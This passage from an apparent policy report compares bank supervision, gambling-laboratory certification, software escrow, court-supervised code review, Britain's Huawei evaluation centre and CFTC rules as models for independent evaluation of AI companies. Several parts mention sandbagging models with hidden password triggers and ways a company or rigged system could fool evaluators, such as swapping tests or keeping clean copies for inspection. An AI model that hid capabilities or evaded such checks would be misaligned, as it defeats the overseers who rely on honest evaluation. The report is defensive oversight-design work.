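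The scope of this power is less clear. The Act covers bookkeeping, accounting, statistical "or similar functions". A credit-scoring model probably counts as statistical, but a general-purpose language model that a bank rents from an AI company is harder to classify. In any case, examiners could look at the service the bank receives, which is much narrower than the model's full range of capabilities.

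The agencies issued a joint statement on supervising core providers in September 2026. In December, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, asked Congress to affirm explicitly that the agencies may supervise service providers and take action against them, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). He said they already have this authority, but his request suggests he expects someone to dispute it.

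### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The press called one of them the "London Whale" because his positions were large. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners on site at the bank.

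In January 2012, the office's value at risk went over its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The bank had a new model for calculating value at risk almost ready. When the office switched to it at the end of the month, its reported value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The trades were no safer, but the office was back under its limit and the traders kept adding to their positions.

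JPMorgan's internal investigation later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, with staff copying data from one to the next by hand. It also contained a mistake in arithmetic. To measure how far a rate had moved, the model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, then:

correct: (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4
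as built: (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every measured movement and made the market look calmer than it was. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model after limited testing. Someone could have caught the error by rerunning a few cases by hand, without special access.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the bank's reports to the OCC had recorded the breached limits and the coming change of model, but examiners didn't follow up at the time. Between January and April 2012, the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times. The OCC began to ask serious questions only after newspapers wrote about the trades in April.

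The bank had also made the examiners' job harder. It left details of the portfolio out of its routine reports. For a time, it stopped sending the OCC the daily profits and losses of its investment bank, citing worries about leaks. When examiners criticised the office in 2010 for not documenting its investment decisions properly, the office's head rebuked the examiner in charge. The OCC didn't make sure the office fixed the problem.

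So the examiners had a right to the information and held much of it, but they still let the bank change its measure of risk just when the old measure indicated that it should stop. An AI company could do something similar by rewriting a dangerous-capability test just as its next model is about to fail it. An evaluator's contract can guard against this fairly easily by requiring the company to report any such change in advance and run the old and new tests side by side for a while.

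### Growing close to the bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He interviewed about two dozen of its staff in 2009. They said people there avoided conflict, waited for consensus and deferred to the banks they supervised. One said that "capture", in which supervisors come to see things as the bank does, had set in within three weeks on the job.

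Part of the reason was practical, since resident examiners need a steady flow of information and a bank can slow that flow for an examiner it dislikes. An inspector on a short visit has less to lose by being unpopular.

Carmen Segarra's case drew attention to the same problem when it became public in 2013. The New York Fed had hired her in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs from inside. She concluded that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest, and she says her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and denied that her findings were the reason. She sued and lost, but the court didn't decide whether she was right about Goldman. In recordings she had made, which were published in 2014, examiners discussed how gently to raise a doubtful deal with the bank.

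Neither case shows how much of the examiners' deference came from working inside the bank. Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere, and much of what he heard concerned the New York Fed's own hierarchy. A cautious employer can also make examiners timid when they only visit the bank.

The usual remedies address both causes. Agencies move the heads of resident teams to other banks, typically after about five years. Federal law bars a senior examiner who recently worked on a bank from taking a paid job there for a year after leaving the agency. Reviewers at head office, who don't work with the bank's managers every day, can also check a team's conclusions.

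However, a team can lose knowledge of a firm when its examiners rotate, as happened at JPMorgan. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had identified risks in the bank's Chief Investment Office years before the losses and had proposed examinations that never took place. When the New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011, the team lost much of what it knew about the office. The new members were presumably less attached to JPMorgan, but they knew less about where to look for risks.

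### American supervision since 2025

US regulators have recently been making bank supervision lighter. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Gould was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee. The effect on keeping examiners at banks continuously will depend on how the OCC applies those limits to its largest banks, which have had their own supervision unit since October 2025 (OCC, 2025). *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve is dividing its supervision into five regions and plans to raise the bank size at which tougher standards start.

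The OCC and FDIC have also changed what examiners may criticise. A rule with an effective date of November 2, 2026 defines "unsafe or unsound practice" and revises how the agencies issue matters requiring attention, according to GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*. The rule directs examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

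Gould (2026), in *One Year Accomplishments*, argued that every hour a bank spends on unnecessary requirements is one it can't spend on lending. He also promised more direct checks of large banks' balance sheets and shorter deadlines for fixing problems. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to drop the new limits on examiners' criticism, because the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

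JPMorgan's losses can support either side. The bank still made a record profit in 2012, so someone who cares only about whether banks survive could argue that examiners' time was better spent elsewhere. But the early signs were all problems of process: poor documentation, breached limits, and a model that ran on copied spreadsheets. By the time the financial risk was obvious, the bank already held the trades. The case for examining process seems stronger for AI models, because a company can't use the year's profits to make up for a leaked or dangerous model.

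Ratings don't yet show whether the lighter approach works. About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024, but Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, noted that the Federal Reserve had also revised how it rates them. The rise may reflect better management or easier rating standards.

### What residence would need at an AI company

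Resident examiners would not be limited to a one-week visit. In the sandbagging contest, for instance, a resident could have prepared the hacking demonstration that the blue team had no time for. Residents would also learn which engineer to ask about a strange result.

A bank examiner's legal power is harder to reproduce. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, but an AI company can usually let an evaluator's contract run out. A contract could narrow the gap by setting a fixed term that the company can't cut short because of an unwelcome finding, listing records the company must produce on request, and giving the evaluator the right to tell a regulator or the public if the company refuses. The evaluator would still depend on the company for its next contract, which only a law or outside funding could change.

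Staff should rotate in stages, so that the team doesn't lose its knowledge all at once. If four evaluators each stay for two years and one is replaced every six months, three of the four always have at least six months' experience. The team's notes can stay on the company's machines for the next person to read. Colleagues who work elsewhere should review the conclusions before the company sees them. This arrangement takes more people than a single visit, and few people can do white-box work, so a small evaluation organization may be able to staff only one such team.

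## Sending the system to an accredited laboratory, as gambling regulators do

Gambling laboratories routinely do the kind of checking that would have caught the error in JPMorgan's value-at-risk model. Before casinos may offer a new slot machine to the public, a laboratory tests it against numerical rules for how it must behave.

### From submission to certificate

In Nevada, a manufacturer normally gets a certificate from a private laboratory and then applies to the state, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026).

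GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements Document* (2020) requires manufacturers to send its laboratories a machine that works exactly like the ones casinos will receive. They must also send the source code, the tools that turn it into a working program, the calculations behind the payouts, and two sets of the storage devices that hold the machine's software.

Engineers then read the code. Many follow GLI-11, a standard for gaming devices that GLI (2016) wrote and Maine has adopted. Under it, reviewers look for bias, mistakes, malicious code and "undisclosed switches or parameters" that could affect the outcome. An example would be code that pays a jackpot whenever someone bets one coin, then three, then two.

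A manufacturer could still show the laboratory clean code and install a different program. To rule this out, the laboratory builds the program from the source code and compares its hash with that of the program the manufacturer submitted. If the hashes match, the engineers have read the code that the machine runs. The laboratory does the same for the tool that collects random numbers for testing, because otherwise the manufacturer could supply a good generator for the test and install a poor one. GLI can also read the code at the manufacturer's premises and watch the build there.

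The random number generator decides where the reels stop. To check that it doesn't favour some results, the laboratory collects a large sample and runs several tests, including the chi-squared test:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

Suppose the laboratory spins a ten-symbol reel 1,000 times, so it expects each symbol 100 times. If one symbol comes up 120 times, another 80 times and the rest 100 times, the chi-squared statistic is 20²/100 + 20²/100 = 8. A fair ten-symbol reel stays below about 16.9 in 95% of tests, so this one passes. If the two counts were 130 and 70, the statistic would be 18 and the reel would fail.

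Nevada uses the 95% limit, while GLI-11 applies a 99% level to all the tests combined. Small biases only show up in large samples, so GLI asks for 51 million draws for a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49.

### Checking the payout

Under Nevada's Regulation 14, every bet on a machine must return at least 75% of the money wagered in theory. The laboratory can check this with arithmetic. Take a simple machine with three reels of ten positions each, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally likely results for a $1 bet:

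| Winning line | Positions on each reel | Winning results | Prize | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 | 1 | $300 | $300 |
| Three bars | 2 | 8 | $40 | $320 |
| Three cherries | 3 | 27 | $10 | $270 |

If each result came up once, players would bet $1,000 and win $890, so the payout is 89%.

Now suppose the installed program has only two cherries on the third reel. The number of winning cherry results falls to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and the payout falls to 80%. This is still legal, but it isn't what the manufacturer declared. Playing the machine would be a poor way to find the difference, because the rare $300 prize makes results vary so much. The measured payout would typically be off by about 10 percentage points after 10,000 games, and by about one point after a million. An engineer who can see the code can find the difference by counting the cherries in the list of symbols.

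### The certificate and the check in the casino

The laboratory signs its certificate under penalty of perjury. The certificate describes the configuration tested, any departure from the standard tests, the problems found, and how the manufacturer resolved them. It also lists a hash of each relevant file as it will appear once installed.

State engineers then write their own explanation of how a new machine works. The manufacturer has 15 business days to correct or confirm it, again under penalty of perjury. The state may also order a casino trial of up to 180 days. The manufacturer pays for the state's review at $200 an hour, with a deposit of at least $13,000.

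Once the machine is in use, an inspector can retrieve the hashes of its programs and compare them with the certificate. According to AGCO, Ontario also requires machines to send hashes to a central monitoring system on request. These checks guard against altered programs, which Nevada regulators found in 1989 in some of the machines that American Coin Enterprises operated in bars and shops. The company had changed the programs to avoid paying top prizes.

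A rigged machine could store the correct hash and display it on request. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) therefore also require machines to support a keyed hash, which is computed from the file and a chosen key. If the inspector picks a new key each time, the machine can't have stored the correct hash in advance and has to process the file.

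A tampered machine could still keep a clean copy of the approved program to answer inspectors while running another. Nevada requires machines to search any rewritable storage for programs that shouldn't be there and to stop if they find one, but a tampered machine might skip the search. GLI-11 also allows designs in which an inspector removes the storage device and checks it on separate equipment, which avoids relying on the machine's own software.

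Some newer slot machines get their games from a central server. Nevada requires the server to check its programs at least once every 24 hours, and requires at least two people to take part in any administrator access.

Nevada still specifies SHA-1, an old method of computing hashes. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A manufacturer could in principle prepare a harmless program and a harmful one with the same hash, and submit the harmless one. A keyed hash with a fresh key would distinguish them, as would a newer method such as SHA-256.

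### Who runs the laboratory and who pays

State laboratories used to do more of this work. Around 2011, Nevada decided to let manufacturers choose and pay a private laboratory. Mark Lipparelli, the head of the state's gaming board, said its engineers would now "watch the watchdog", according to a news report on the website of BMM, another large test company. Since July 2024, the board has relied on private laboratories' results as far as possible, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Roca, *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*. New Jersey still runs a state laboratory.

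Manufacturers pay for testing whether the laboratory is state-run or private, but they can't take their business away from a state laboratory that finds too many faults. A private laboratory negotiates its fee with the manufacturer and presumably hopes for more work. But several states can use the same private laboratory's tests, which saves manufacturers from paying for similar tests in each state.

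Nevada tries to limit the conflict of interest in several ways. A private laboratory and its staff may not own a stake in any gambling manufacturer or help design its products. An engineer who recently worked for a manufacturer must wait a year before testing a product they worked on there. The laboratory must use state-approved test methods, have colleagues review each other's work, and report any manufacturer that tries to influence it improperly. State officials may enter its premises at any time.

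The Nevada Gaming Control Board also requires laboratories that certify gaming devices to hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. An outside body checks whether the laboratory's staff are competent, its equipment and methods are suitable, and its records would let someone else repeat a test. Accreditation is good evidence that the laboratory performs its tests properly, but it provides little evidence about whether those tests would catch a clever cheat.

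The tests often come from the industry. GLI says many regulators use its standards as a starting point for their own rules, so the company sells tests against standards it wrote. But it sent the draft of its GLI-11 standard to thousands of regulators, manufacturers, casinos and others, and received thousands of comments.

Britain leaves more of the detail to the company and its test house. The Gambling Act 2005, in its section *Gambling software operating licence*, allows the Gambling Commission to set standards for gambling software and require companies to submit to tests. For online gambling, the Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* requires outside testing only where the Commission considers it necessary, mainly to check that casino, bingo and virtual betting games are fair. An approved test house must test new products before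 release, and the Commission receives the report. The company chooses the test house and agrees the scope with it, which must be enough to assess compliance. A 2016 reform changed how the Commission handles game updates and added scrutiny of the payout rates that companies advertise, according to *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling* (2017), a review by the government's Regulatory Policy Committee.

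Laboratories also accumulate their customers' secrets. Nevada requires them to treat everything they receive as confidential and to control who can access it. But they must also keep all submission and testing records indefinitely, even after they stop testing for the state, though a laboratory that closes can hand its records to the state instead. Keeping records indefinitely makes sense when regulators may need to investigate a machine years later, but it would be dangerous for AI weights.

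### The engineer who tampered with the machines he tested

Ron Harris was a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, where he looked for flaws in gambling software and had access to manufacturers' source code. In the early 1990s, he used that position to rig slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. By most accounts, he altered the program that inspectors used to check machines in casinos, so his colleagues unknowingly installed the cheat.

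He then turned to keno, a game in which players guess which numbers a machine will draw. He knew how one machine's random number generator worked and wrote a program to predict its results. In January 1995, an accomplice won $100,000 at a casino in Atlantic City. Staff became suspicious when the accomplice seemed unexcited and asked for cash, and the investigation led to Harris, who later went to prison.

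The state laboratory didn't prevent the fraud, because Harris worked there. He could change a tool that other inspectors trusted, and nobody checked it independently. A second engineer who built the tool from its source code and compared hashes would probably have found the change. That wouldn't have stopped the keno fraud, since Harris only needed to remember how the random number generator worked. Nevada now requires background checks and peer review at private laboratories, though peer review covers the quality of tests and may miss what an engineer does with knowledge gained from them.

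### The lottery program with three special days

Eddie Tipton worked in information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for American state lotteries and supplied computers for their draws. He wrote code for the random number generator. The program switched to a method whose results he could predict if the draw fell on one of three dates each year, on certain days of the week, and after a certain time in the evening.

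In one of the games, Hot Lotto, players picked five numbers from 39 and one from 19, which gives almost 11 million combinations. Tipton could reduce the likely winners to a few hundred and buy tickets for them. He or his associates won prizes from draws in several states between 2005 and 2011. The scheme was exposed because he bought a winning ticket in Iowa, worth more than $14 million, and the people who tried to claim the prize would not say who had bought it. Investigators released a security video of the purchase in 2014, and colleagues recognised him. Investigators later found a draw computer from Wisconsin with its old software intact. When they set its clock to the date of a suspicious draw, it produced the same winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

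Statistical tests had almost no chance of catching this. A laboratory that collected its sample on a random day would pick one of the three dates less than 1% of the time. On those dates, the numbers could still look evenly distributed, because Tipton had made them predictable without making some more common than others.

Prosecutors first alleged that someone installed the code after an outside audit, but later accounts place it in the software that the laboratory certified. If it was installed after the audit, someone outside Tipton's control should have compared the software's hash with that of the certified version before each draw. If it was already in the certified software, the reviewers had the code but missed a few lines that made the result depend on the date, and a matching hash would only have confirmed that the rigged program was the approved one.

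### Random-looking numbers that outsiders could predict

A generator can be honest, pass its statistical tests and still be easy to predict. Here is a very simple one, in which "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16:

next number = (5 × current number + 3) mod 16

Starting from 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then 1 again. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once per cycle, so it passes a test of whether the numbers appear equally often. But anyone who knows the formula can predict that 11 follows 8.

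Real generators have far longer cycles, but some older ones had the same weakness. In 2014, a casino in St. Louis noticed that some of its slot machines had paid out far more than they should. Brendan Koerner later described the method in *Wired*. A player filmed about two dozen spins with a phone and sent the video to colleagues in St. Petersburg, Russia, who had studied the machine's generator. They worked out where the generator was in its sequence and sent back timings that made the phone vibrate a fraction of a second before each of the best moments to play. Four members of the group later pleaded guilty or faced charges in the United States. Nobody had tampered with the machines, so checking their hashes would not have revealed the problem.

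A bad starting point can also make a generator predictable. In 1994, a player at the Casino de Montréal won about C$600,000 at keno by picking 19 of the 20 winning numbers three times. The keno machine started from the same number every morning, so it repeated the same sequence.

Nevada bans a fixed starting number and requires existing kinds of software generator to keep running between games, at a rate of at least 100 steps a second. This makes prediction harder, though someone who knows the formula can still try to work out the timing. For machines it approves from January 1, 2027, Nevada will require a cryptographically secure generator, whose next output nobody can practically predict from earlier ones. Machines approved before then can follow the old rule. Ontario's regulator, AGCO, already has a similar requirement. Nevada's new rule will take effect more than twelve years after the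 St. Louis case. A laboratory that tests only against a written standard may keep certifying machines with a known weakness until someone changes the standard.

### Could a laboratory hold an AI company's weights?

Gambling laboratories do well at ordinary certification because the program they test stays fixed until someone approves a change, and because the rules define what counts as a pass. The most capable AI models mostly lack both advantages.

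Hardware is probably the easiest problem. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 1 TB, so running it requires at least eight AI chips with 141 GB of memory each, plus room for working data. Fine-tuning every weight can take about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores gradients and running averages. That is 16 TB in total, which would fill more than 110 of these chips. A laboratory could rent them, or use a method that needs less memory because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The laboratory would also need the company's software for running the model, which reveals the architecture and some engineering know-how.

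Security is a much bigger obstacle. A laboratory would have to protect the weights at least as well as the company does, and a second copy gives thieves another place to attack. If the laboratory tested several companies' models, one break-in could expose all of them. It would have to delete each model after testing, but neither it nor the company could prove that no copy remained. Escrow raises a similar problem.

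Code review doesn't work well for AI models either. Engineers can read the line that checks the date in a lottery program, but a model's weights have no such line. The password-locked models in the sandbagging contest had a hidden trigger much like Tipton's, but the blue team had no source code to search. A laboratory also can't rebuild the weights from the training data to check where they came from unless it can afford to repeat the training, and even then small differences in computation could produce different weights.

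Companies also release new versions of their models every few months and may adjust filters and standing instructions every week. If a laboratory takes four weeks to test a model that the company changes weekly, its report will describe a version several changes out of date.

Nevada has the same problem with online gambling, and it lets companies release some changes before a laboratory certifies them. According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board, a company can notify the state of minor software changes that have no regulatory effect and release them immediately, then get them certified within 180 days. Some larger changes need state approval before release, but certification can still come later. In an emergency, such as an active cheat, the state can approve a repair before certification, and the company must send it to a laboratory within 15 days.

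An AI company could use a similar system for changes to its website or billing software. A minor change to the weights would be harder to define. Che and colleagues restored apparently lost knowledge with very little fine-tuning, so a short update could matter a great deal. New weights should probably get at least a quick repeat of the main tests, however small the company says the change is.

The lack of an agreed pass mark may be the hardest problem for a laboratory that issues certificates. Nevada has set a minimum payout of 75% for gambling machines, but nobody has settled on the score in dangerous biology, for example, that makes a model unfit for release. A laboratory could still measure the score reliably, report its method, and leave a regulator or the company to decide what score is acceptable. Accreditation could help with repeatable tests, such as a fixed set of questions asked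 before and after fine-tuning, but it would be premature for an open-ended search for sandbagging.

### Checking which model the public gets

The hash check carries over best, because it does not require anyone outside the company to hold the weights.

Nevada's definition of a control program suggests what to hash besides the weights. It covers any software that affects whether a player wins, from the random number generator to the payment of prizes, and leaves out most graphics and sound. For an AI model, the equivalent list would include at least:

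| Item | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Alter the model's abilities or its willingness to refuse |
| Standing instructions | Change how the model treats a request |
| Safety filters and their settings | Let through answers that the tested version blocked |
| Software that runs the model | Load other weights or skip a filter |
| List of tools the model can use | Let the model act on the internet or run code |

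The company can then change its website without invalidating the evaluation, but must report any change to the items on the list. It could hash all these files once a day, as Nevada requires of game servers, and send the results to the evaluator. A keyed hash with a new key each day would stop the company from resending an old result.

Companies often serve compressed versions of a model to save money, and these have different hashes from the original. The evaluator should record every version in use and run at least some tests on each. Matching hashes don't prove that customers get the approved files, just as a slot machine could keep a clean copy for inspectors while running different software. Attestation, a signed hardware report of which software is running, can help show what customers get. Without it, the evaluator would have to visit and check the servers, preferably choosing them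 at random.

Accredited laboratories could also test AI models without receiving the weights. GLI's engineers sometimes go to a manufacturer and watch it build its program. AI evaluators could likewise bring their test questions, fine-tuning examples and written methods to the AI company's servers. Harris's case suggests that at least two people should check the evaluators' tools, and Tipton's suggests that the company's security staff shouldn't have sole control of the deployed copy.

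## Depositing a copy in escrow or reading code in a supervised room

A hash can show that a company has changed its software, but it can't restore the old version. An accident investigator may need the exact program that was running that day, and the owner may have deleted it. Escrow guards against this by leaving a copy with a third party. In a supervised reading room, the owner lets outsiders examine the code but keeps the only copy.

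### How software escrow works

Customers mainly use escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's failure. If one small company maintains the program a state agency uses to pay benefits, and that company goes bankrupt, the agency needs the source code to keep the program working.

Virginia's IT agency, VITA, gives public bodies model terms in VITA's *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025). They work like this:

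1. The supplier signs an agreement with an escrow agent and names the state as the beneficiary. It must do this before the state signs the main contract.
2. The supplier deposits the source code, a list of every tool needed to build and run it, and documentation that would let a stranger maintain it. It does the same for later versions.
3. The agent checks each deposit within 30 days and sends the state a written report.
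4. The state can ask for the deposit if the supplier goes bankrupt, breaks the contract or fails to provide support for 60 days.
5. After a release, the state may pass the code to another company to maintain.

Virginia's terms require the agent to make a series of increasingly demanding checks:

| Check | What the agent does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Confirms that the files are readable and free of viruses, and that any decryption keys are there | The code could be incomplete |
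| Inventory | Looks for build instructions and everything else needed to recreate the developer's setup | The instructions might not work |
| Compile | Builds the program from the deposit | It could be a different version from the customer's |
| Binary comparison | Compares the result with the program the customer runs | It might not run on other machines |
| Full usability | Runs the rebuilt program in the customer's environment | Both copies could share a fault |

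Many customers get much less. Traverse Legal's *What Is a Software Escrow Agreement and Why It Safeguards Business Continuity* says that an agent doesn't evaluate the code unless the contract requires it to. The escrow agent NCC's standard agreements let the parties choose between a basic integrity test and full verification, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

VITA puts the usual price of escrow at $1,000 to $2,000 a year, and verification can cost extra. Suppliers often want the customer to pay. VITA's *Source code escrow* notes that paying has an advantage for the customer, because a bankrupt supplier may stop paying the escrow agent just when the customer needs the code.

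### Deposits of voting-machine code

Several US states require makers of voting systems to deposit their code. North Carolina passed such a law in 2005, after a voting system in Carteret County ran out of storage and lost more than 4,400 votes. The law covered all software relevant to how a system worked. Diebold, then a leading manufacturer, asked a court for protection from the requirement, because its machines used Windows and it couldn't deposit code that belonged to Microsoft. The court dismissed the case, and Diebold left the North Carolina market.

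Escrow preserves the code but doesn't by itself let anyone test it. North Carolina therefore gave state officials, political parties and counties buying voting machines a separate right to have the code reviewed.

A review can find flaws in source code that could go unnoticed for years if the code were only stored in escrow. In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, had University of California researchers read the source code of voting systems from three companies. Within about two months they found serious flaws in all three, although the systems had passed earlier laboratory tests. Bowen withdrew the state's approval and restored it only with strict conditions.

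### Reading code under a court order

US courts have a lot of experience letting people read an opposing company's code. In a patent case, for example, one company may accuse another of using its invention in a program. The accuser's experts need to read the program's code, but the accused company doesn't want a rival to have a copy.

Reviewers usually read the code in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection. They leave their phones and laptops outside, someone records who visits, and the owner may watch to make sure nobody copies the code. Reviewers can ask for short printed extracts.

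The Northern District of California, the federal court that covers Silicon Valley, publishes a template called the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Its optional category for source code includes programmers' comments, revision histories and engineering specifications. Under the template, an outside expert can't be a past or current employee of either side or its competitors, or expect to become one.

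The template also discourages owners from calling everything secret. If the other side challenges a label and talks fail, the owner has to ask the court to uphold it, normally within 21 days of the challenge, or the label lapses. The owner also has to prove that the material deserves protection. An AI evaluator's contract could use the same rule, with an arbitrator in place of the court.

Judges sometimes approve stricter terms. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013) describes a case in which reviewers had to read Apple's code and take their notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. They couldn't bring phones, so Apple promised a landline. The court also refused to let them make electronic copies. If Apple objected to a request for a printout, the reviewers had to justify the request. Notes can reveal what a reviewer suspects, so a contract that requires reviewers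 to take notes on the owner's equipment should also bar the owner from reading them.

Courts have already applied this method to AI. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), a court order in a case involving Microsoft, required the company to make AI training data available on a secured laptop in a secure room. The company had to provide adequate search tools and show the data as it normally kept them, so it could not prepare a tidier version for the visit.

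Reviewers need search tools because they cannot read all the code. Three reviewers who each read 300 lines an hour for six hours a day would read 108,000 lines in 20 working days, but a large company's code can run to millions of lines. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* warns that lawyers often accept restrictions without understanding how they affect the expert's work. An evaluation team should therefore have the person who will read the code check the room's rules before anyone signs them.

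### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain tried a much larger version of supervised review with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied equipment for many of the country's phone and broadband networks. The government worried that flaws in the equipment could let an attacker spy on the networks or shut them down. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists read Huawei's source code and tested its products.

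Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff needed the level of security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically for six months. By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff. That year it moved into a building that both the government and Huawei's headquarters had inspected, and Huawei approved the building to hold all the company's source code.

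An oversight board, set up in 2014, reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. Other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The board also commissioned Ernst & Young to audit each year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre's money, hiring, choice of work or reports. The audit didn't cover the staff's technical ability or the security of the building and its computers.

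This arrangement produced frank criticism. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) described 39 product evaluations in 2018 and several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Some were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, and some had survived from earlier versions. The board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. All the board's members, including the one from Huawei, agreed to the report.

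### Why the centre couldn't match the code to the products

Network equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files that a compiler produces from source code. The centre's staff read the source code, so they needed to show that it produced the binaries running in British networks. Gambling laboratories do this by building the program themselves and comparing its hash with the original's, but that only works if the same code produces the same file every time.

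If a compiler writes the time of day into each program it builds, two builds from identical code will have different hashes even though they behave the same way. The centre therefore aimed for "binary equivalence", which allows such differences if someone can explain them.

Huawei's way of building software made this very hard. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier projects, and some of its compilers gave different results depending on the machine's settings. Its products contained several copies of the same component, and two copies with the same version number could contain different code. The centre couldn't recreate many of these conditions in Banbury.

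By early 2019, Huawei had provided four products for a trial. The centre had managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on versions of other software that their networks didn't have. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board still couldn't be confident that the code the centre's staff had examined was the code in the networks.

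The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. By 2019 Huawei intended to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan. The centre could find faults and report them to the network operators, but it couldn't make Huawei change how it wrote software.

Matching did improve. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded eight builds in 2020 that met the NCSC's standard, and Huawei promised the same for all network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year. Even so, the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. A match proves only that reviewers read the right code, which may still be of poor quality.

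The 2021 report also shows how an owner's control can cause trouble without obvious bad faith. A contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Huawei was also late to renew the letter that let the centre's director manage its money and staff, and to deliver six of nine requested pieces of hardware. The board found that the late deliveries did no harm, but it insisted that no contract should restrict the NCSC's choice of products. An evaluator working at an AI company should have the same freedom to choose which version of a model to test.

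By then, American sanctions had disrupted the centre's work so much that Huawei had moved the centre into a separate company, which Huawei still indirectly owned. In July 2020, the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC feared that new US rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some products.

### Regulation AT and the trading firms' code

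Huawei agreed to the centre because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, tried and failed to get access to source code by writing a rule.

Most futures trading is now electronic, and software can do serious damage quickly. In December 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT (Automated Trading). Among other things, it would require firms that trade by algorithm to keep their source code in a "repository", with a record of every important change, and to produce the code under the CFTC's ordinary rules on business records. Those rules let any representative of the agency ask for records without a subpoena, which the CFTC otherwise needed to get source code.

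Some groups supported the idea. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that regulators couldn't reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret, that hackers might steal it from the government, and that taking it without a subpoena was unconstitutional. Many also took the word "repository" to mean that the CFTC wanted to store everyone's code centrally. The agency denied this in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), but the word had already created a lot of opposition.

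Other critics doubted that the code would explain much. At a meeting in June 2016, people from trading firms said that after a fault they would look first at log files, which record what the system did and when. Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012 supports their point, because someone who read only the new code would have missed the cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to install that code on one of eight servers, where an obsolete function then sent out millions of orders.

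The revised proposal of November 2016 took up several of these points. Firms would keep their code, change records and log files for five years. CFTC staff could see them only with a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners would have to approve either one. The staff could inspect the code at the firm, or on computers without a network connection.

The commissioners approved this version by two votes to one, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). Giancarlo dissented, arguing in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) that a subpoena lets the owner contest what the agency takes and when, while a special call would give the owner no say. He also saw no gain in speed, since both needed a vote. The CFTC replied that subpoenas suit investigations of suspected violations, and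 that it might need code to understand a market disruption even when it didn't suspect anyone of a violation.

Giancarlo also noticed that the promised safeguards weren't binding. The agency's explanation mentioned on-site inspection and offline computers, but the rule didn't require either, and it didn't require the agency to return the code. A week earlier, the OCC had disclosed that a former employee had downloaded thousands of files onto two thumb drives and couldn't find the drives.

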